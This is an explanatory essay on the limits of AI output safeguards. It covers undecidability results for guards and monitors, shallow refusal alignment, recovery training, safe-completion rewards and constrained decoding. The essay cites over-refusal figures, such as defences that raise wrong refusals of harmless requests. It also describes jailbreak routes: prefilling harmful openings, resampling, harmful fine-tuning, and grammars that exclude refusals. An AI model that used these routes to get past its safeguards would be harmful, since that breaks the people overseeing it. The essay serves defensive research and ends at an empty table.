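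In a November 2026 paper, Amer and colleagues focus on whether an algorithm can tell if a text is forbidden. They start with guards, which judge complete outputs. A policy is a set of forbidden texts, and it is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether a given text is in the set. An exact guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

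If the policy is decidable, the guard can run the algorithm that decides it and block whatever is forbidden. Conversely, if we have an exact guard, we can use it to decide whether any text w is forbidden. The guard takes a prompt as well as a text, and it only has to be right about texts that the model can produce from that prompt. So we first try every combination of a prompt and a random seed until the model produces w. This search eventually succeeds because the model can produce every text. We then give the guard w and the prompt we found, and its verdict tells us whether w is forbidden.

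If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, we could add a list of corrections to it and obtain an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. By the same argument, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues apply the theorem to several kinds of policy:

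| What the policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A text search finds the phrases |
| Every false sentence of arithmetic, and no true one | No | Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| Programs that would take a harmful action when run | No | A version of Rice's theorem, which covers most questions about what programs do |
| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to a harmful action | No | The message can tell the reader to carry out any program |

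The reader in the last row follows instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem is not about persuading people.

Suppose a home assistant writes scripts, and its owner forbids any script that would unlock the front door. A script might run a long calculation and then unlock the door, so it is forbidden only if the calculation finishes. No guard can judge every such script correctly before it runs, because that would require solving the halting problem. A monitor that watches the script run can block the unlock step when the script attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the calculation will finish.

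Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors, which states that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite traces are forbidden. The proof is similar. We can apply a monitor to each prefix of a trace in turn to find out whether it would let the trace run to the end. An exact monitor lets through all the permitted traces and no others, so this procedure decides the policy. The rule about the front door easily meets the theorem's condition, because the algorithm only has to look for an "unlock" step in the trace.

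But if the violation is delivering a message, the monitor has the same problem as the guard. The trace "w !" is forbidden exactly when the message w is forbidden, so a monitor that always judged "!" correctly would decide the policy on messages. If that policy is undecidable, no exact monitor exists, even though the rule is a safety property. The owner of the home assistant can get around this by monitoring the machine that runs the script. This workaround is usually unavailable when a person reads the message and acts on it later.

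A schema limits which texts a model can produce, but the theorem can still apply. Amer and colleagues note that undecidability remains an obstacle if the model can still produce enough texts to encode the halting problem, and that restricting the format of programs doesn't help unless it also limits what the programs can compute. A schema with a text field of unlimited length therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the field can hold any program. A schema with a fixed set of true-or-false fields does, because it allows only finitely many outputs. Since undecidability is just as much of an obstacle in prose as in JSON with a free text field, it can't explain why a model would refuse in prose and comply in JSON.

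### Harm that depends on what the reader can decode

Glukhov and colleagues draw a broader conclusion about output checks, which they call censorship. They distinguish semantic censorship, which depends on a text's meaning, from syntactic censorship, which depends on its form, such as whether it contains a listed word. Like Amer and colleagues, they use Rice's theorem to show that semantic censorship is undecidable for texts that describe programs. They also prove a result that holds even for responses of limited length.

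The result assumes that an encoded message is as harmful as the original if the recipient can decode it. For example, suppose the assistant that must not reveal 7391 writes "Gate 8402". The automaton allows this message, but a resident who knows that the assistant has added one to every digit, with 9 becoming 0, can recover the code.

Suppose a rule allows at least one text, a, and forbids at least one, b. Some reversible encoding turns b into a. If the recipient might know that encoding, a could be an encoded b, and the rule would have to forbid a too. So a rule that also forbids encoded versions of forbidden texts has to allow everything or nothing.

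This proves that an output by itself doesn't determine what a particular reader can learn from it. The result is weaker as a claim about practice, because an encoding that turns the access code into "lemon" is useful only to someone who already knows the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually need an encoding that works when they don't know the output in advance, and they assume that the model can apply the encoding accurately. The result also doesn't cover checks that read both the request and the response, which could detect an instruction to add one to every digit. The wording is more cautious in the published version, *Position* (2024), where the meaning of an output "can become impossible to verify" if the model can encrypt it.

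### Bounded responses and average error

Amer and colleagues point out that an exact guard is possible in principle for real models because they have a length limit. The limit makes the number of possible responses finite, so a guard can check each response against a finite list of forbidden ones. This doesn't contradict Glukhov and colleagues, because Amer and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed set of texts, regardless of what a reader can decode from them.

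Someone still has to compile the list, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ possible responses of just eight tokens. For an undecidable policy, there is no general method for constructing the guard from the length limit. If there were, we could decide whether any text is forbidden by constructing the guard for texts of that length and running it. Amer and colleagues note that this doesn't show that an exact guard for any particular system is unavailable or would require a lot of computation.

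Their theorem also sets no lower limit on the average error. An imperfect guard must be wrong about infinitely many texts, but those texts may almost never come up. If a finite set of responses accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces, a guard could pass the permitted responses in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden response through, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, although for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can construct one for every possible set.

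A guard with a low average error can still allow large losses if attackers choose what it has to judge. Let α be the proportion of uses that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum loss from each success. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however low the average error. For instance, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least £10,000, the expected loss is at least £5 per use. The same formula applies when the policy is decidable, so even a rule that an algorithm could check perfectly can lead to large losses if the guard in use has a weakness that attackers can find.

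## What does a refusal at the start of a response guarantee?

Version 2 of the claim treats a refusal as an opening-only check, one that settles the whole response in its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied whether two small open models behave like this and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of their output. They called this "shallow safety alignment", where alignment means the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

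### The 2024 measurements

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses were harmful. The base versions have only learned to predict text. The aligned Llama opened its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

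If the opening does most of the work, a base model should become much safer when someone else writes the opening for it. Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base models continue. These are some of the results:

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama base | Harmful responses, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
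| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had no safety training, so the improvement came from ordinary text prediction. Text that begins by declining to help rarely goes on to help. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making refusals likely at the start of a response.

To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions one token at a time. They used a harmful answer to each instruction, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k, both versions received the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. The comparison between their probabilities for the next token was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

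D = Σ p_aligned(v) × log(p_aligned(v) / p_base(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero if the two versions agree exactly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the aligned version gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base version gives 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.76. If the aligned version gives 0.5 and 0.5 and the base version gives 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.02.

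The aligned model's predictions differed from the base model's mostly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. After that, the two models made nearly the same predictions. When the aligned Llama model had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, up from almost never.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who write example responses for training don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Second, reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, scores responses the model itself has written. A model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalise what follows a harmful opening.

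Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that across a range of models, refusal rates fall to near zero as the supplied part of a harmful answer gets longer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that a similar test on Qwen-3-8B drew harmful content 47.4% of the time.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises several findings about which parts of a network are responsible for refusals, including one that about 50 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) mediate safety behaviour in Llama models, and another that a single neuron can be enough to disable safeguards. A few components could in principle act at every token, so these findings alone don't show that refusals depend on the opening of a response.

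Forcing a response to open with a refusal also works better on some requests than others. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tested this as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B. A judging model scored 99.0% of responses as correct on one set of harmful requests and 74.5% on another. On one set of harmless requests, the share of refusals rose from 10% to 29%.

### Why training changes so little after the opening

Only the first words of a refusal are hard to predict. After "I cannot", even a base model can guess much of what follows, which leaves training little to correct. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this observation into a theorem. They define autoregressive consistency as the condition that for every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that at every later position t

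p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₜ) > 1 − ε

Here x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of a response from the training data. Once the response has begun, the base model assigns each next token a probability close to 1.

Standard training on example responses pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.7 at p = 0.3 and only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result about the gradient, which measures how much the model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. After position t_c, the gradient is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how sensitive the model's raw scores are to those changes. If the training steps are small enough, the later predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The result covers training on example refusals and a common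 method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rises sharply after the opening and then levels off at around 0.5, in both refusals and harmful answers. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, because there are usually many good ways to continue. But if ε is 0.5, the theorem's bound is C, and the gradient is below C at every position anyway. The theorem therefore explains an idealised case. The divergence that Qi and colleagues measured is still the stronger evidence that training concentrates on the opening.

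Autoregressive consistency also makes a refusal opening less reliable. When Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage inside an otherwise normal refusal, aligned models went on to produce harmful content more than 75% of the time. This shows that harmful content can follow a refusal opening. Because the researchers wrote the passage themselves, the rate doesn't measure how often models drift into harmful content on their own after refusing.

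### Making the decision explicit

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make use of shallowness. They reason that if the first part of a response largely determines the rest, the model should use that part to decide what to do. Their method has the model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a line with the decision "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then its reply.

The model is trained by reinforcement learning on conversations already labelled as harmful or benign. In one version, it receives a reward of 1 if the decision in its last turn matches the label and it also writes a non-empty reply, so a correct decision alone isn't rewarded. No other model has to judge the reply.

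The tests used conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. This version raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. On attacks written by people, the hardest of the five test sets, the share after training was only 58.5% for Llama and 75.2% for Qwen. On one test, the share of requests wrongly refused rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen, though Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest.

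They also overwrote the decision to see whether the reply would follow it. When they set it to "REFUSE", even models that had the instructions but no extra training gave safe replies every time. When they set it to "COMPLY", those models became much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than them. Training had therefore affected the replies as well as the decisions.

Then they left "REFUSE" in place and added the start of a harmful reply after it. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model lost its protection more gradually, but training helped Qwen only slightly. Ma and colleagues describe the defence as "shallow by construction" and exclude attackers who can write part of the response.

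Software could make the decision binding by reading the decision line and ending the response at "REFUSE". Ma and colleagues instead rely on the model to follow the decision it has written.

### What the first k tokens can settle

Some requirements, such as "the reply begins with an apology", depend only on the opening of a response. A requirement is fixed by the first k tokens if any two responses with the same first k tokens either both meet it or both break it. (A response shorter than k tokens can be padded with blank tokens.) Later tokens can't change whether the response meets such a requirement. It is a safety property, since the first k tokens of any violation are a bad prefix.

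The opening of a response doesn't usually determine whether the whole response is harmless. Let x be a request and u an opening of k tokens that has a harmless continuation v and a harmful continuation w. A check that reads only x and the first k tokens receives the same input for the responses uv and uw, so it must give the same verdict on both. It therefore either lets the harmful response uw through or blocks the harmless response uv.

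The argument holds no matter how intelligent the check is or how much computing power it has. Randomness doesn't help either. If a check blocks u with probability r, it wrongly blocks uv with probability r and wrongly passes uw with probability 1 − r, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

How much this matters depends on how often the model produces each continuation. Take the bakery's assistant, which must never mention marzipan. Suppose that 1,000 replies open with "Here's a classic fruit cake recipe", and that 300 of them go on to mention marzipan. The best an opening-only check can do is pass all 1,000 and be wrong 300 times. In general, let p(u) be the probability of opening u and q(u) the probability that a response with that opening is harmful. Then the lowest possible error rate is

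Σ p(u) × min(q(u), 1 − q(u))

This is small if most openings reliably indicate what follows. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the aligned models never produced harmful content after a supplied refusal opening, so q(u) was close to zero for those openings. Ordinary refusals work because of this regularity. An attacker who can change what usually follows an opening, or make every response open the same way, can remove it.

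None of this relies on Schneider's theorem, and checking only the opening fails even though the marzipan rule is a safety property. So the lemma supports version 2 of the claim but not version 1.

### Undecided doesn't mean satisfied

Runtime verification, the study of checking systems while they run, has a standard way to describe what a prefix guarantees. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) gives each prefix one of three verdicts: "satisfied" if every possible continuation meets the requirement, "violated" if every possible continuation breaks it, and "undecided" if both outcomes are possible. A bad prefix is one with the verdict "violated".

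The bakery's assistant shows how the verdicts on an opening and on a whole reply can differ:

| Reply so far | "The reply begins with 'Sorry'" | "The reply never mentions marzipan" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| "Sorry, I can't" | Satisfied | Undecided |
| "Sorry, I can't recommend that marzipan" | Satisfied | Violated |
| "Sorry, I can't help." (end of reply) | Satisfied | Satisfied |

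An opening-only check goes wrong at the second row because it stops reading while the verdict on the marzipan rule is undecided, then treats the verdict as "satisfied". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that a monitor has observed only the beginning of a run and shouldn't treat it as a completed one.

An every-prefix monitor also lets a reply continue while the verdict is undecided, but it checks again at the next token. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to build such a monitor as a finite-state machine that outputs one of the three verdicts after each step. The automaton for the access code 7391 works similarly. All four of its states correspond to "undecided", and the missing transition corresponds to "violated".

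Some schemes divide "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". "Possibly true" could reflect that a refusal opening makes harmful content less likely, but it is still not a final verdict.

A refusal guarantees that a response is harmless if it is the complete response. *SafeThinker* (2026) proposes a system that first assesses the risk of each request and answers the most dangerous ones with a fixed refusal. Once software has sent that text and closed the response, nothing harmful can follow. The remaining risk is that the system misjudges the request.

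### Why a tendency to refuse is not an execution monitor

An execution monitor applies the same test to every step, whereas a model's refusal is only likely, and sampling sometimes produces a different response. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, the chance of at least one compliant answer in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Qi and colleagues report that repeated attempts with different sampling settings elicited harmful content from the aligned Llama model on 54.9% of requests.

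Schneider also requires the monitor to be isolated from the program it watches. A refusal is not isolated, because the same parameters and text produce both it and the rest of the response. Anyone who can change them can change the refusal too. In a test by Qi and colleagues, six steps of further training on harmful examples raised the aligned Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were in the first few tokens. A training method that held those tokens nearly fixed kept the rate at 4.6% after the same kind of attack, compared with 88.9% for standard training.

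For a long response, the main difference is that a monitor must keep checking, whereas a model refuses partway through only if its training has made refusal likely at that point. The divergence measurements suggest that standard safety training mostly doesn't make refusal likely partway through a response.

A learned refusal has some advantages over an execution monitor. The model can consider the whole request before writing anything, and it can offer a safe alternative instead of just stopping. But a learned refusal doesn't provide the guarantee that comes with checking every prefix.

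### Training models to recover

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse immediately half the time and after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

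Before this training, the aligned Llama model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when supplied with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when supplied with 40. After the training, these rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. Usefulness fell only slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether this kind of recovery carries over to other positions. They compared it with further training on plain refusals, and with a method of their own that inserts harmful passages at various points in a refusal and trains on the insertion that the model finds hardest to recover from. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat then produced harmful content after a supplied passage of 25 or 100 tokens:

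| Further training | Passage at the start (25 / 100 tokens) | Passage inside a refusal (25 / 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery at the start | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery at any point | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

Models seem to learn recovery best for the situations they train on. Training for recovery at any point greatly reduces failures inside a refusal, but it doesn't improve on the simpler method at the start of a response. On Gemma-2-9b, its failure rate at the start was 13.8% for 25 tokens, compared with 7.1% for the simpler method.

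According to *Any-Depth Alignment*, models with this sort of deeper training also do poorly on long passages, refusing only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. That paper's own method, which draws on the model's existing safety training, kept refusals near 100% and wrongly refused almost no harmless requests. This result complicates the diagnosis in *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), which describes a "gatekeeper failure" in which a model detects a harmful request but not the harm in an answer already under way. The model may still be able to detect that harm but fail to act on it.

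### Rewarding the whole response

OpenAI changed what its training rewards. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse based mostly on the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this could be with an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which refused one request for pyrotechnic details but fully answered another that sought the same information in more neutral words.

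With safe completions, a model may answer fully, give only the general information that the policy allows, or decline and suggest alternatives. Each response then gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

For example, a detailed but forbidden answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Both h and s depend on the prompt and the final response, so a response that starts with an apology still gets 0 if forbidden details follow.

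Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses. On clearly malicious prompts, it was about as safe overall but slightly worse when the request involved illicit behaviour. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%.

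The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses involved moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not account for the whole improvement.

The reward covers the whole response, but only during training. When someone uses the model, nothing calculates s and stops a response that scores badly. The model also trains on its own responses, so if it seldom starts a harmful answer, it gets little practice at abandoning one. Qi and colleagues identified this gap in reinforcement learning, and it could remain here. The evaluation used ordinary ChatGPT prompts, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves when a caller controls part of the response.

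### Withdrawing caller-written openings

Many of these tests require someone other than the model to write the start of the response. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can do this. Some companies have also offered it as a feature, usually called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for skipping introductions, enforcing formats such as JSON and keeping Claude in character.

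Anthropic has removed prefilling from its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if a request supplies the beginning of the response. The *migration guide* confirms this for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Earlier models still accept prefills, and developers can still include messages attributed to Claude elsewhere in a conversation.

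Anthropic says it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It doesn't present the change as a safety measure or report any effect on jailbreaks, although it lists getting around unnecessary refusals among prefilling's former uses. The change stops callers from writing a compliant opening directly, but it doesn't affect how the model would continue from one.

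Anthropic recommends structured outputs to developers who used prefills to force a particular format. Like prefills, structured outputs give the caller some control over how a response begins, because the schema limits even the first token.

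## Why can a required output format make refusal impossible?

A model can write a refusal in a schema's free text field, but it often has no way to refuse when the schema allows only a number or a choice from a fixed list.

### How the mask works

Constrained decoding leaves the model itself unchanged and acts only when the software picks the next token. Let L be the set of complete outputs that the grammar allows, x the prompt, and w the text so far. At each step the software does three things:

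1. It finds every token v that could come next in a valid output, meaning that wvz is in L for some continuation z, which may be empty.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is the mask.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

The new probability of an allowed token v is therefore

p_L(v | x, w) = p(v | x, w) / Σ p(u | x, w)

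where the sum runs over every allowed token u.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates masking with a grammar for sums. The mask removes a closing bracket after "1", because there is no opening bracket for it to match, but allows one after "(1". The token that ends the response follows a stricter rule. The software allows it only if the text is already a complete output, so the model can stop after "1+2" but not after "1+".

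This is hard to program because a single token can contain half of the word "true" or two closing brackets at once. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some fast implementations let invalid text through, and that others removed valid tokens or never finished preparing the grammar. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that one program allows exactly the right tokens, and found a bug in the program's published design that could let a response end partway through a word or symbol. Their proof assumes that spaces between words and symbols don't change the meaning, which may not hold for languages such as Python.

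### Masking a 97% refusal

Suppose a customer asks the bakery's assistant, which must never mention marzipan, what traditionally covers a Battenberg cake. The caller's grammar allows only two outputs, "Marzipan" and "Icing". With invented probabilities, the first step looks like this:

| First token | Model's probability | Does the grammar allow it? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
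| "Sorry" (refusal) | 0.97 | No | 0 |
| "Marzipan" (forbidden) | 0.02 | Yes | 0.02 / 0.03 ≈ 0.67 |
| "Icing" (harmless) | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 / 0.03 ≈ 0.33 |

The assistant breaks the rule two thirds of the time with the grammar, compared with 2% without it.

The mask keeps the original 2 to 1 ratio between the two remaining answers, "Marzipan" and "Icing". In general, if the forbidden answers that fit the grammar have a total probability of h and the harmless ones have s, the model gives a forbidden answer with probability h / (h + s). This formula doesn't include the probability of refusing. Further training might raise that probability from 0.97 to 0.9997, but if "Marzipan" and "Icing" shrink to 0.0002 and 0.0001, the probability of "Marzipan" under the mask is still two thirds.

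*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that masking one token at a time can also distort the model's preferences. Suppose our assistant stops after "Marzipan" only 10% of the time and otherwise continues "is something I can't discuss", but stops after "Icing" 80% of the time. The one-word answer "Marzipan" then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and "Icing" has 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the software let the model write freely and discarded every invalid response, only 20% of the remaining answers would be "Marzipan". With the mask, 67% are, because the software picks the first word without accounting for what the model would have written next. The mask then blocks the rest of the sentence, so a refusal that starts after the first word is lost too.

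### The mask as a monitor

*ChopChop* (2025) presents a framework for constraining what a program's text means as well as its form. It defines constrained decoding as keeping the text completable according to a monitor, which makes the mask a runtime enforcer. The mask works like an every-prefix monitor, except that it makes the software pick another token instead of ending the run. Schneider considered monitors that let a program substitute another step, and concluded that this option would not change which policies monitors can enforce.

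An exact monitor stops every run that breaks the policy and no others. Basin and colleagues call the first property soundness and the second transparency. Research on constrained decoding uses much the same pair of properties. The method in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) produces only valid outputs, and it doesn't change an output that would have been valid anyway.

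But the policy here is the grammar. The mask correctly removes "Sorry" because an apology violates the grammar, just as a missing bracket does.

### Two promises in one

The schema guarantee combines a safety property with a liveness property. The safety property is that every prefix can still become a valid output. A prefix that can't is a bad prefix, because no later tokens can make it valid. The liveness property is that the output is eventually complete, which is a liveness property because any unfinished text could still reach its end later. Together they give the full guarantee, because a response that ends is valid if every prefix was completable, up to and including the ending.

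The mask on its own enforces only the safety property. A model could open a text field and write the letter "a" forever without violating it, because a closing quotation mark and bracket could still complete the object at any point. OpenAI warns of a similar problem in JSON mode, an older feature that guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema. Without an instruction to write JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

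Collura, Tit and colleagues make the same point about grammars with nested structures in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026). A mask checks that some valid ending exists but not how far away it is, so a model can keep opening new brackets when it should be closing old ones. A larger token limit doesn't necessarily help. Their method estimates the number of tokens needed to finish and discards any option that would need too many.

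A token limit also makes the second promise enforceable. "The output is complete within 500 tokens" is a safety property, because if the output is incomplete at 500 tokens, no later token can fix that. The mask in *TruncProof* (2026) allows a token only if a valid output remains possible within the limit. For instance, suppose the model is writing a text field and needs one token to close the quotation marks and another to close the bracket. With three tokens left, it can write one more token of text, but with two left, it can only close the quotation marks.

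*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that a mask of this kind is the least restrictive possible, since any looser mask would let some model produce an invalid output. For the schemas in that paper, the limit affects only the last 17 to 38 tokens. If even the shortest valid output is too long, the software can report this before it starts.

### A promise to finish and a monitor that can only stop

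These methods succeed because a mask can steer a response towards completion, while an execution monitor can only stop it. If the bakery adds a monitor that stops any response about to mention marzipan, and it stops one at `{"covering": "`, the caller gets an incomplete object. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because an empty response isn't a valid object either.

Basin and colleagues require the empty trace to comply with the policy. An empty response complies with "never mention marzipan", but not with "always return a complete object and never mention marzipan". A monitor that can only stop a run therefore cannot enforce the combined rule, even if it recognises marzipan perfectly. Hamlen and colleagues identified this limit for policies that a monitor's own intervention would break.

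A stronger monitor could hold back "Marzipan" and insert "Icing". But if the grammar allowed only "Marzipan", no mechanism could satisfy both halves of the rule, and someone would have to decide which half to relax.

### When no refusal fits the grammar

Whether the model can write a refusal depends on whether the grammar contains one. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, state the condition in terms of sets. Let R be the set of refusals. If R ∩ L = ∅, then

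P(the response is a refusal) = 0

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the one that ends it. A response outside L either contains a token after which no valid output is possible or ends before it is complete. In both cases, the mask gives one of its tokens a probability of zero, so the whole response has a probability of zero. This applies to any refusal outside L, however likely the model would be to refuse without the mask.

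In tests on ten models, Zhang and colleagues found that requiring responses to follow an ordinary programming language's grammar raised the share of harmful responses by more than 30 percentage points on average.

The condition is narrower than "structured output prevents refusal". Here is how it applies to some formats the bakery might use:

| Required output | Is there a refusal in L? | Can the model write one? |
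|---|---|---|
| An object with a free text field | Yes | Yes, inside the field |
| "Marzipan", "Icing" or "Declined" | Yes | Yes, by choosing "Declined" |
| "Marzipan" or "Icing" | No | No |
| A whole number of grams | No | No |

In the first two rows, a refusal is possible but may still be unlikely. Safety training mostly affects the opening of a response, and a model that has learned to open with "I can't help with that" now has to put those words after a bracket, a field name and a quotation mark. Better training could fix this weakness. In the last two rows, the format rules out a written refusal, so training cannot produce one.

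For programming languages, whether the format rules out refusal depends on how refusal is defined. Zhang and colleagues define refusals as plain sentences such as "I cannot assist with that", which aren't valid programs. Most programming languages allow free text in some places, however, so R ∩ L would not be empty under a broader definition. Their measurements therefore combine refusals that the grammar excludes with refusals that it allows but the models hadn't learned to write.

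### Which steps can the model still prevent?

When a model refuses in its own words, it normally has something like the target control that Schneider required of a monitor, because it can begin an apology at any token and then end the response. A strict grammar removes both abilities by giving the words of the apology zero probability and preventing the response from ending until the output is complete.

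Basin and colleagues distinguish steps a monitor can prevent from steps it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A token is like a clock tick when the grammar allows no other token at that point, because it then gets a probability of 1, even if the model had given it one in a million. If the grammar allows several tokens, the model can still avoid one by giving another a higher probability. Under the marzipan rule, the violation cannot be prevented if the grammar allows only "Marzipan", but it can be if the grammar also allows "Icing".

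*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) extends this scheme by treating a monitor's ability to block actions separately from its ability to add them. Schneider's monitors can block any action but add none. A model writing freely can do both, because it can avoid any word and add an apology anywhere. Under a strict grammar, it can still avoid some words but can't add the apology.

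The provider's own software runs outside the grammar, so it can still cut off a response partway or send its own signal. A required format can therefore block refusals that the model writes without disabling every kind of monitor.

A format that rules out refusal may still allow a harmless response. Let H be the set of harmful outputs. A refusal is possible only if R ∩ L is nonempty, but a harmless response is possible whenever L contains an output outside H. The mask allows every token of every valid output, so the model can always reach a harmless one if it exists. Under the marzipan rule, for example, the model can answer "Icing", which is harmless but isn't a refusal.

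### Training the model to give a harmless answer that fits

Zhang and colleagues use this gap for a defence called CodeShield. It trains a model to write harmless, irrelevant code in response to a malicious coding request when a refusal isn't available. They call this "honeypot code". For every malicious request, the model learns two preferences:

- a refusal is better than harmless code
- harmless code is better than harmful code

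The first preference keeps ordinary refusals in place when the model can write freely. The second takes over when the grammar has removed them.

The harmless code consists of random samples from a public collection of programming answers. These are unrelated to the request, so they don't carry it out. If the model always fell back on one fixed pattern, a caller could write a grammar that excluded it, just as a grammar can exclude refusals. With varied samples, the grammar would have to exclude many kinds of ordinary code, and it would probably also exclude much of what a malicious program needs.

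The training uses direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate scoring model. For a request x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)), where s(x, y) = β × log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

Here p_old is the model before training, p_new is the model during training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so both scores are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the difference in scores is log 4, σ is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

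The training set had 2,000 malicious requests. Each came with one refusal, one harmful program that the target model wrote under the grammar, and five harmless samples. Every harmless sample appeared in two pairs, ranked below the refusal in one and above the harmful program in the other, which makes 20,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve their usefulness.

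In the bakery example, the second preference changes the ratio of "Icing" to "Marzipan", which refusal training leaves unchanged. It might raise the probability of "Icing" from 0.01 to 0.0295 and lower that of "Marzipan" from 0.02 to 0.0005. The refusal's probability would stay at 0.97, but with the mask in place the assistant would say "Marzipan" about 1.7% of the time instead of 67%.

To check that the harmless code was what made the difference, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of models on refusals and harmful programs alone. The table gives the average share of harmful responses on two sets of malicious coding requests:

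| Model | Extra training | Free response | Code grammar in force |
|---|---|---|---|
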